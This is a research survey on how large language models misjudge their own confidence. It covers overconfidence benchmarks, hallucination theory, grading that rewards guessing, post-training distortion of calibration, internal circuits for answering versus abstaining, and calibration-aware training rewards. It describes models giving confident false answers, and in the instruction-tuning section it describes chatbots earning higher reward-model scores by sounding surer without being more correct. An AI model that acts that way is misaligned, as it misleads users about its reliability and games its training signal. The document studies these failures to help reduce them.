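Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check replies for signs that a model had used specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in 71% of the replies by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides a better test of reasoning without recall, because 692 of its replies showed no such signs. Its ECE on these replies was 0.037, compared with an average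 of 0.133 for the chat models' replies without such signs. The hard-easy effect remained after the researchers removed the suspect replies.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, avoids the problem by using simulations of peer review, loan defaults and secret messages between AI systems, in which the true probabilities are known. One memo, for example, describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and few customers, whose chance of default is exactly 12.3%. The models see 25 example memos with their outcomes and then estimate the probability for new ones. Among the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two subjects. But the published score measures only how far the estimates are from the true probabilities, so it does not show whether the models were overconfident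 or underconfident.

### Is the hard-easy effect just noise?

Psychologists found the hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s, and some attribute it to statistics rather than to a human tendency to boast. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Suppose a model states the correct confidence for a random half of the questions and a random number between 0 and 100% for the rest. On questions where the correct figure is 10%, its stated confidence will average 30% (half of 10 plus half of 50). Where the correct figure is 90%, it will average 70%. The model will seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even though it has no general tendency toward either.

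Sorting questions by a model's own results can create a similar pattern, much as choosing exam questions that models fail makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. LifeEval avoids this error because it uses life tables to determine how difficult each question is. It can't rule out noise in the models' stated confidence, but its results show how much noise would be needed. If the models sometimes stated the true probability and sometimes a random number averaging 50%, about 61% of their replies would have to be random to produce the result at the narrowest range, but only 27% at the widest. A single rate fits both results only if the random replies average about 66%, so on this simple account the models' confidence was both noisy and too high.

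The study can't separate random variation in stated confidence from a stable failure to adjust confidence to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence barely changed with difficulty, which produces a strong hard-easy effect even if the model gives the same figure each time it is asked the same question. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask each question repeatedly. Averaging the replies would reduce random errors but not a stable misjudgment.

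Noise is a less plausible explanation for the reasoning models' results, because their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

### The Dunning-Kruger study

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in four models. They gave each model 1,500 questions from each of four public tests (24,000 trials in total) and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer.

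| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

The conclusion that weak models are the most overconfident depends on Kimi K2, whose score on HellaSwag is suspiciously low. In this test, the model picks the best of four endings to a passage. Kimi K2 got 99 of 1,500 questions right (6.6%), while guessing would have given about 375. A model that merely didn't know the answers would not score that far below chance. On trivia questions with free-text answers, Kimi K2 scored 3.9%.

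The most likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to find many of Kimi K2's answers and marked them wrong. The model may have written out an ending instead of giving its letter, or reached its length limit before answering. Ghosh and Panday do not say how they scored replies the program couldn't read, so readers can't confirm this from their paper. Formatting problems may explain less of its scores on the other two tests, which were 39.3% and 43.6%.

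Some of the published standard deviations for the confidence scores are also impossibly large. If every score lies between 0 and 100 and the mean is m, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m × (100 − m)). For Claude Haiku 4.5 this limit is 34.7, but the published figure is 41.0. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the limit is 7.1, but the published figure is 16.1. Either some recorded scores were outside the scale, perhaps because the program picked up the wrong number, or the calculation was wrong. Ghosh and Panday cite the 41.0 as a sign that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to difficulty, but it can't support that claim because it isn't possible on a scale of 0 to 100.

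The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which less accurate models are more overconfident, disappears without Kimi K2. The other three models, from most to least accurate, were overconfident by 19, 11 and 27 points. Even with reliable data, models that all state about 95% confidence would show this pattern, because the least accurate model would have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) provides some independent evidence for the pattern. It tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages and found that weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were overconfident, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its performance. As with the hard-easy effect, the reason could simply be that confidence varies less than accuracy.

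### Wording and unreadable replies

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with five versions of each prompt and found a scoring failure in their own work like the one that may have affected Kimi K2. Their five main models scored between 71% and 90% on a science test, but between 10% and 20% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring program had looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. Changing the program recovered most of the lost accuracy.

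The program can also fail to find a confidence figure in a reply. After one rewording of the prompt, it could read Mistral-7B's confidence in fewer than 5% of replies on three of the five tests. With other wordings, the share was between 29% and 100%. Averaging over all the wordings would have hidden this failure.

Researchers must decide how to treat unreadable replies, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Eighty replies are readable, with a mean confidence of 85%, and 60 of them are right.

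| Treatment of the 20 unreadable replies | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 85% | 10 points |
| Count them as wrong, also at 85% confidence | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Replace them with random guesses at 25% confidence | 65% | 73% | 8 points |

Michael and colleagues left out unusable replies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with random guesses at 25% confidence. Of the 15 models it tested, GPT-5 Nano had the highest share of replaced replies, at 18.7%. Many of the unusable replies were refusals to quote copyrighted books.

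On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question, the five main models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The models remained overconfident when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On easier tests, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than token probability.

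Confidence in individual answers is less stable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two formats for asking about confidence and found a correlation of only 0.126 between the results. The study had set 0.60 as the minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property of the model. A stated confidence of 80% in one format is therefore a poor guide to what the model would state in another.

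### Confidence in African languages

Most of these studies use English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, with the instructions always in English. Stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability in the African languages (0.561 versus 0.429), but the two had about the same error in English.

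Grimbly used separate prompts for the two measures, which complicates the comparison. The models chose the same option under both prompts for only 73% of the African-language questions. But the extra error remained on the questions where the choices matched, so different answers do not fully explain it. The difference between the two measures was small on another test, of whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that the result depends on the task as well as the language.

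Difficulty also affects the comparison between languages. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.60 against 0.82). When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to match the accuracy in the African languages, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared. Calibration was then worse in English, with ECE 0.09 higher.

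When the study compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the AUROC difference remained. The models were still less accurate on these questions in the African languages, so the study can't determine whether their confidence is a weaker indicator of accuracy in those languages or the questions are harder for them.

Grimbly used past results to convert each confidence score into a more realistic one, which lowered the ECE for token probability from 0.43 to about 0.05. The correction did not help a model decide which questions to decline, because it left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

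Confidence expressed in words is also an imperfect guide to accuracy in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's answers that expressed strong certainty were wrong. Answers from Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however certain they sounded.

### Results for models from 2026

Evidence on newer models comes from tests on different subjects, so it does not give one current figure for overconfidence. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for benchmark reports to routinely include calibration measures.

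*ConfidenceBench* has 200 private questions, including calculations, puzzles about moving objects and questions that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer and smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the worst score, 0.367. Random guessing with 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875.

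Models from the summer of 2026 differed widely even on an easy test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models to read values from images of charts and tables, using 34 underlying questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
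| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it made several times as many mistakes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones and also found differences between models released only weeks apart. Confidence was inflated among the models tested in June but better matched to accuracy in the leading models from July.

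A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models tried to infer the age of an answer's author. Their stated confidence varied more with which model was guessing than with whether the guess was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

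Newer models did better on questions about changes to the land in satellite images. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.79 for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two Claude models stated confidence of 90% or more in only 1.9% and 4.8% of their answers, and all of those answers were correct. GPT-6 Astra stated that level of confidence in 45.4% of its answers, and 98.9% of those were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was probably underconfident, since its correct answers had a mean confidence of only 72% and it was right 79% of the time even in the lowest confidence group.

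GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated its ability to solve open problems in geometry. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model list problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, then attempt them over about three weeks. The researchers kept 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its forecasts. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of solving each one, but it solved nine (10.3%).

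| Forecast chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

These figures are forecasts of future work, not confidence in finished answers, and they depend on how much time and computing power the model had. The model also chose the problems, and a model with noisy judgment will tend to choose those whose chances of success it has overestimated. Choosing the problems would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, because it should succeed on 60% of the problems to which it gives a 60% chance, whichever ones it chooses.

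The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to attempt. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

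## Why models misjudge their own answers

A confident false answer can have several causes. The model may never have had a chance to learn the fact, its developers may have rewarded guessing, or later training may have distorted the confidence it states. Researchers have also found internal signs of doubt that have too little effect on a model's reply. These explanations are compatible, but they rest on different kinds of evidence.

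| Proposed cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some facts follow no pattern and are rare in the training text | Mathematical proof under simplified conditions, and controlled simulations | Admit ignorance or look the fact up |
| Tests give no credit for "I don't know" | Proof that guessing raises the score; the effect on developers' choices is inferred | Announce a penalty for wrong answers |
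| Training after the first stage distorts confidence | Comparison of six models before and after it | Reward accurate confidence during training |
| Models give higher confidence to answers in their own turn | Experiment with identical answers | Present the answer as the user's |
| Internal signs of doubt have too little effect | Interventions in small open models | Read the internal signals directly |

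### False statements from accurate training text

Kalai and colleagues set out the best-known theory of the problem in a 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version revised for the journal Nature, adds experiments. The theory begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence it learns from is true.

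The proof relies on a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the same source as the training text and are true. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can do the task if it accepts every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of statements it judges wrongly and V the number of valid statements. Then

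rate of false statements ≥ 2 × m − V / E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability the training source gives them.

The model can misjudge a statement in two ways, and both lead to false output. The first is accepting an error, which means assigning it a probability above 1/E, at least twice the error's weight in the task. The second is rejecting true statements, which the training source produces with some total probability. When δ is small, the model must give about the same total probability to everything it rejects. Each valid statement it rejects has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E, and the rest goes to errors.

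Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. A model that has learned only how people write birthdays gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore rejects the true date along with the false ones, which makes it wrong on half of the task (m = 0.5). Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for its answers. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

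The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know". But if the training text always gives a date at that point, that answer would make δ, Kalai and colleagues' weak measure of miscalibration, equal to 1, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

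This part of the theory explains why models make false statements, but not why they give inflated percentages when asked for their confidence. In the birthday example, the model's probability of 1/365 for each date is correct. The chatbot misleads the reader by picking one date and stating it in the same form as a date it has learned.

### Facts that appear only once

The theory also estimates how many such gaps a model has. Suppose the training text has ten sentences that give birthdays. Six are about Albert Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and two lesser-known people have one each. Two of the ten sentences, or 20%, state a fact that appears only once. An estimate that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing uses this share as the probability that the next birthday will belong to someone the text has not mentioned. The model may have memorized the facts that appear once, but a large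 share of them suggests that many other facts are missing.

For N training examples with a share s of facts that appear once, and at least E possible wrong answers to each question, Kalai and colleagues prove that with 99% probability

rate of false answers ≥ s − 2 / E − (35 + 6 × ln N) / √N − δ

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" states that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. This summary omits the correction terms in the paper's formula. With 364 possible wrong dates and no miscalibration (δ = 0), the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million training examples and only 8% for one million.

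In controlled simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data increased. They then made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, which supports the theoretical claim that making a pretrained model less calibrated can reduce such errors.

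Rarity does not explain every false answer. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times, on authors' websites and in other publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor internal representation of the facts, but they did not test this.

Counting letters is a clear example of poor representation. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model processes the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning can't recover facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday.

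### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist because developers judge the results with tests that reward guessing. They examined ten influential tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" can score lower than a hallucination.

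Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of L points for a wrong answer, the usual calculation for such penalties applies: answering pays only if the probability p of being right is greater than L / (1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when p exceeds a threshold t therefore sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

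L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. For t = 0.75, it is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a mistake, because a penalty of 2 makes it worthwhile to answer whenever p is above two-thirds. A model with a 70% chance of being right would gain 0.1 points on average under a penalty of 2 but lose 0.2 under a penalty of 3. The version in Nature has the correct figure. (The preprint also reverses the rule in one sentence, where it recommends "I don't know" for answers whose chance of being right is greater than the threshold.)

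Partial credit for declining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t changes the scores to 1, −t / (1 − t) and 0. Giving 0.75 points for declining therefore encourages caution as much as deducting 3 points for a mistake.

### An experiment with stated penalties

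Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on SimpleQA, along with a simple way to reduce false answers. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted, and otherwise the reply became "I don't know". The table shows scores per 100 questions. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. In the last two columns, the prompt included an equivalent rule that gave half credit for declining to answer.

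| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check | Net score, rule stated | Net score, rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the net score for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the models less likely to mislead. Stating the rule without the check also helped, especially for Grok 4 and GPT-5, so these models had been guessing partly because they weren't told how the test would treat mistakes.

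The models remained overconfident even when told the rule. With stated thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved accuracy when the prompt said that only right answers would count. In that condition, when the model's two answers differed, it picked the better one instead of declining to answer. The improvement therefore came from a different method, not just from telling the model how it would be scored.

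Accuracy alone can understate what a model knows, as a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. But GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and gave wrong answers to only 20.8%, while o4-mini was wrong on 76.8%. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. If the answers it had already given stayed the same, only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so declining those questions was reasonable.

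These experiments show that grading can make a more careful method look worse and that stating a rule changes how models answer. How companies choose and advertise models makes it plausible that developers' reliance on accuracy caused current chatbots to guess, but the experiments do not show this. Testing it would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules.

### Objections to the theory and the remedy

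Kalai and colleagues accept that stated penalties have a weakness, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions scoring and still guess in ordinary conversations. A test with a hidden penalty would be closer to ordinary use, and could measure whether a model treats a mistake about an elevator's weight limit as worse than a mistake about an acronym. But people disagree about how harmful different mistakes are, so testers would struggle to agree on the penalties.

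The scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or a refusal, but a chatbot can say "probably in the autumn", leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. The theory counts a biography as one error whether it has one false date or is full of fabrications, though Kalai and colleagues say that degrees of error would be more natural for long replies.

Kalai and colleagues disagree with critics who conclude from such theories that hallucination is inevitable, because their proof applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text in the sense measured by δ. A program that combined a fixed list of answers with a calculator and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

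Kalai and colleagues argue that better knowledge or web search would not remove the grading problem, because some questions will always lack an available answer, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. They also doubt that a few special tests for hallucination can change much while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. A company could still give hallucination tests more weight in its own decisions without waiting for every public leaderboard to change.

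Calibration measures do not replace a penalty for false answers, because a perfectly calibrated model can still mislead readers who ignore its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer all 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Pretrained models often have well-calibrated token probabilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies, and less well calibrated afterward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues examined this change in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

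For each model, the researchers compared the pretrained version with the instruction-tuned version, which the developer had trained further to follow requests. They ran the tuned version with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Public chatbots are tuned models used in this format, so comparing them only with pretrained models would mix the effects of the tuning and the format.

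On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. The chat format added 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The increase in ECE from tuning ranged from about 2 points for the largest Llama model to 32 for the smallest Gemma model.

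The researchers also asked for confidence in other ways. These are the average ECEs over the six models:

| How the researchers read confidence | Pretrained | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The errors are large partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that stated 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60. The pretrained models also did badly when they had to state a percentage, and tuning made this worse. Their good calibration therefore applies mainly to token probabilities.

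The chat format did not harm every model; the smaller Llama model's stated percentages were better calibrated with it than without it. Instruction tuning had a more consistent effect. It combines example conversations, human preferences and other training, and the researchers compared the models only before and after the whole process, so they couldn't tell which part was responsible.

One possible cause of overconfidence is the reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. Developers usually train it on people's choices between replies, then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that reward models often favor confident replies whether or not they are correct. A chatbot can therefore raise its scores by sounding surer, without learning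 any new facts. To counter this, Leng and colleagues calibrated the reward model.

Xiao and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation, that training for human preferences shifts probability from plausible alternatives to one answer. The model's preferred answer then has a high token probability even when the evidence for it is weak. Later training does not have to damage calibration, though, since reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models in the life-expectancy test.

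### Higher confidence in the model's own turn

In the same study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 points when measured with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale.

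The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including options the model would have rejected, and added up its confidence in all four. The total should be 100% because only one option can be right. Depending on the method, it averaged 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn. The models were therefore overconfident in both conditions, and more so about text that appeared to be their own.

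A general tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result. But the two prompts also had different introductions, and one asked about "your answer" while the other asked about "the answer". The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the answer's position and the wording around it.

The pattern also appeared on open-ended questions, school mathematics and TruthfulQA, usually with smaller differences. It is not limited to small open models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, confidence on the multiple-choice questions was 7.6 to 22.2 points higher in the model's own turn, depending on the method.

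A developer can apply the remedy without training the model, by presenting the model's answer as the user's and asking for a confidence score in a separate request. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered the six open models' ECE by 9.8 points with P(True), 17.9 with percentages and 26.1 with the verbal scale. It also improved the Brier score.

Part of this improvement is easy to get, because anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence scores tends to reduce its calibration error. Users also need right answers to score higher than wrong ones. The researchers found no clear separation between scores for right and wrong answers in general. In one group of wrong answers, though, confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. They did not report AUROC, so the study does not establish how much the method helps users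 pick out the right answers.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these lists whether the model's answer is right. If the probe predicts this better than the model's stated confidence does, the lists contain information about correctness that the stated confidence does not convey.

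*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 study by Jon-Paul Cacioli, found that Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct less well than its token probabilities or internal activations did. On 1,000 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible first tokens reached 0.701. The best probe, which read a middle layer at the last token of the answer, reached 0.837.

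Cacioli also reviews three studies from 2026 that looked for the source of the confidence figure a model states. Kumaran and colleagues found that models compute this figure automatically while writing the answer, store it at positions next to the answer, and retrieve it when a user asks. The stored information explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. If this is right, the percentage a model gives after its answer comes from an earlier estimate rather than a new check of the answer.

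Miao and Ungar found that the internal signals for stated confidence and for calibration lie in directions at right angles to each other. In simplified terms, let h be the list of numbers at one point in the model. One direction, u, gives a score for correctness, and another, v, gives a score for stated confidence:

correctness score = u · h

confidence score = v · h

The correctness direction u and the confidence direction v are at right angles when u · v, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. Adding a positive multiple of v to the model's internal state h then raises the confidence score without changing the correctness score. A model could therefore become more confident with no change in its internal evidence about the answer. The geometry does not prove that this happens, because the two scores could still rise and fall together across real questions.

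In a study separate from the medical one described earlier, Zhao and colleagues identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that raise a model's stated confidence in wrong answers. They showed by intervention that these circuits have a causal effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

### Doubts that come too late

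A model can also represent that a question has no answer and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions included some with no definitive answer, some about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some that required several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

They measured each model's tendency to answer just before it produced its first token. At that point, every possible token has a score, and the researchers calculated

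margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an admission of ignorance

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans toward answering. This rule matched the model's actual behavior in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models distinguished between them. But the margin was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

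The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could trace where it came from. They found that a median of 5.2% of components mattered to the decision. Those that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later. Even when a model eventually abstained, the contributions favored answering until about 80% of the way through its layers.

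The researchers then changed the strength of these components. An increase of up to threefold in the ones that favored abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even when the researchers multiplied these components' output by 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. A tenfold increase in the components that favored answering almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions.

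Removing the components that favored answering changed far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), which complicates the picture of two opposing forces. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The experiments show that the components affect the decision, but labels such as "favors answering" describe only part of what they do.

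As a remedy, the researchers trained a small classifier to use these components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. Unnecessary refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, these averages imply that the share of them the model answered fell much less, from about 30% to 25%.

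The method also improved decisions on two new sets of questions, by 6.9 points on average. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the main problem on tests such as AA-Omniscience.

### Training models to state better confidence

Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards give a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, because the reward is the same whether it says 60% or 100%. Developers can change this by subtracting the squared error used in the Brier score. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. Then

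reward = y − (c − y)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the probability that its answer is right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but about 0.24 if it states 95%.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This requires the first term of the formula. If the reward were only the negative squared error, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

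Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), and it improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. This is more direct evidence about the effect of grading than a survey of public tests, because the researchers changed the reward during training. However, their experiments do not show how companies' use of leaderboards has shaped commercial models.

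Later methods change what the model learns from. Cacioli's review includes ConfTuner, which trains models with a similar squared-error measure, and a 2026 method by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which the model writes plausible wrong answers to help calibrate its confidence. Seo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to models stating a confidence level without taking enough account of the particular answer, so they train models to take more account of it. Their explanation fits the finding that models' confidence in four competing options can add up to more than 300%.

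Long replies need a confidence score for each claim. Meyer and colleagues describe LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to add one after every statement. In a small test without such training, they had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about 20 people. Its stated confidence averaged 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted, so a reader would have had little warning about those five.

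Cacioli's training experiment on Gemma 3 4B initially failed. The preregistered plan was to teach the model to state confidence that matched how often it answered a question correctly over repeated attempts. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% (none correct) and 95% (all correct). To avoid training the model on false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right.

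After training, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new trivia questions, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The selection had removed nearly all the low-confidence training examples, so the model learned to state high confidence every time. Under the registered plan, this result meant the project should stop.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model that received the same targets in random order stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the content of the targets and not just from practice at stating percentages. But the model now used almost only two figures:

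| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

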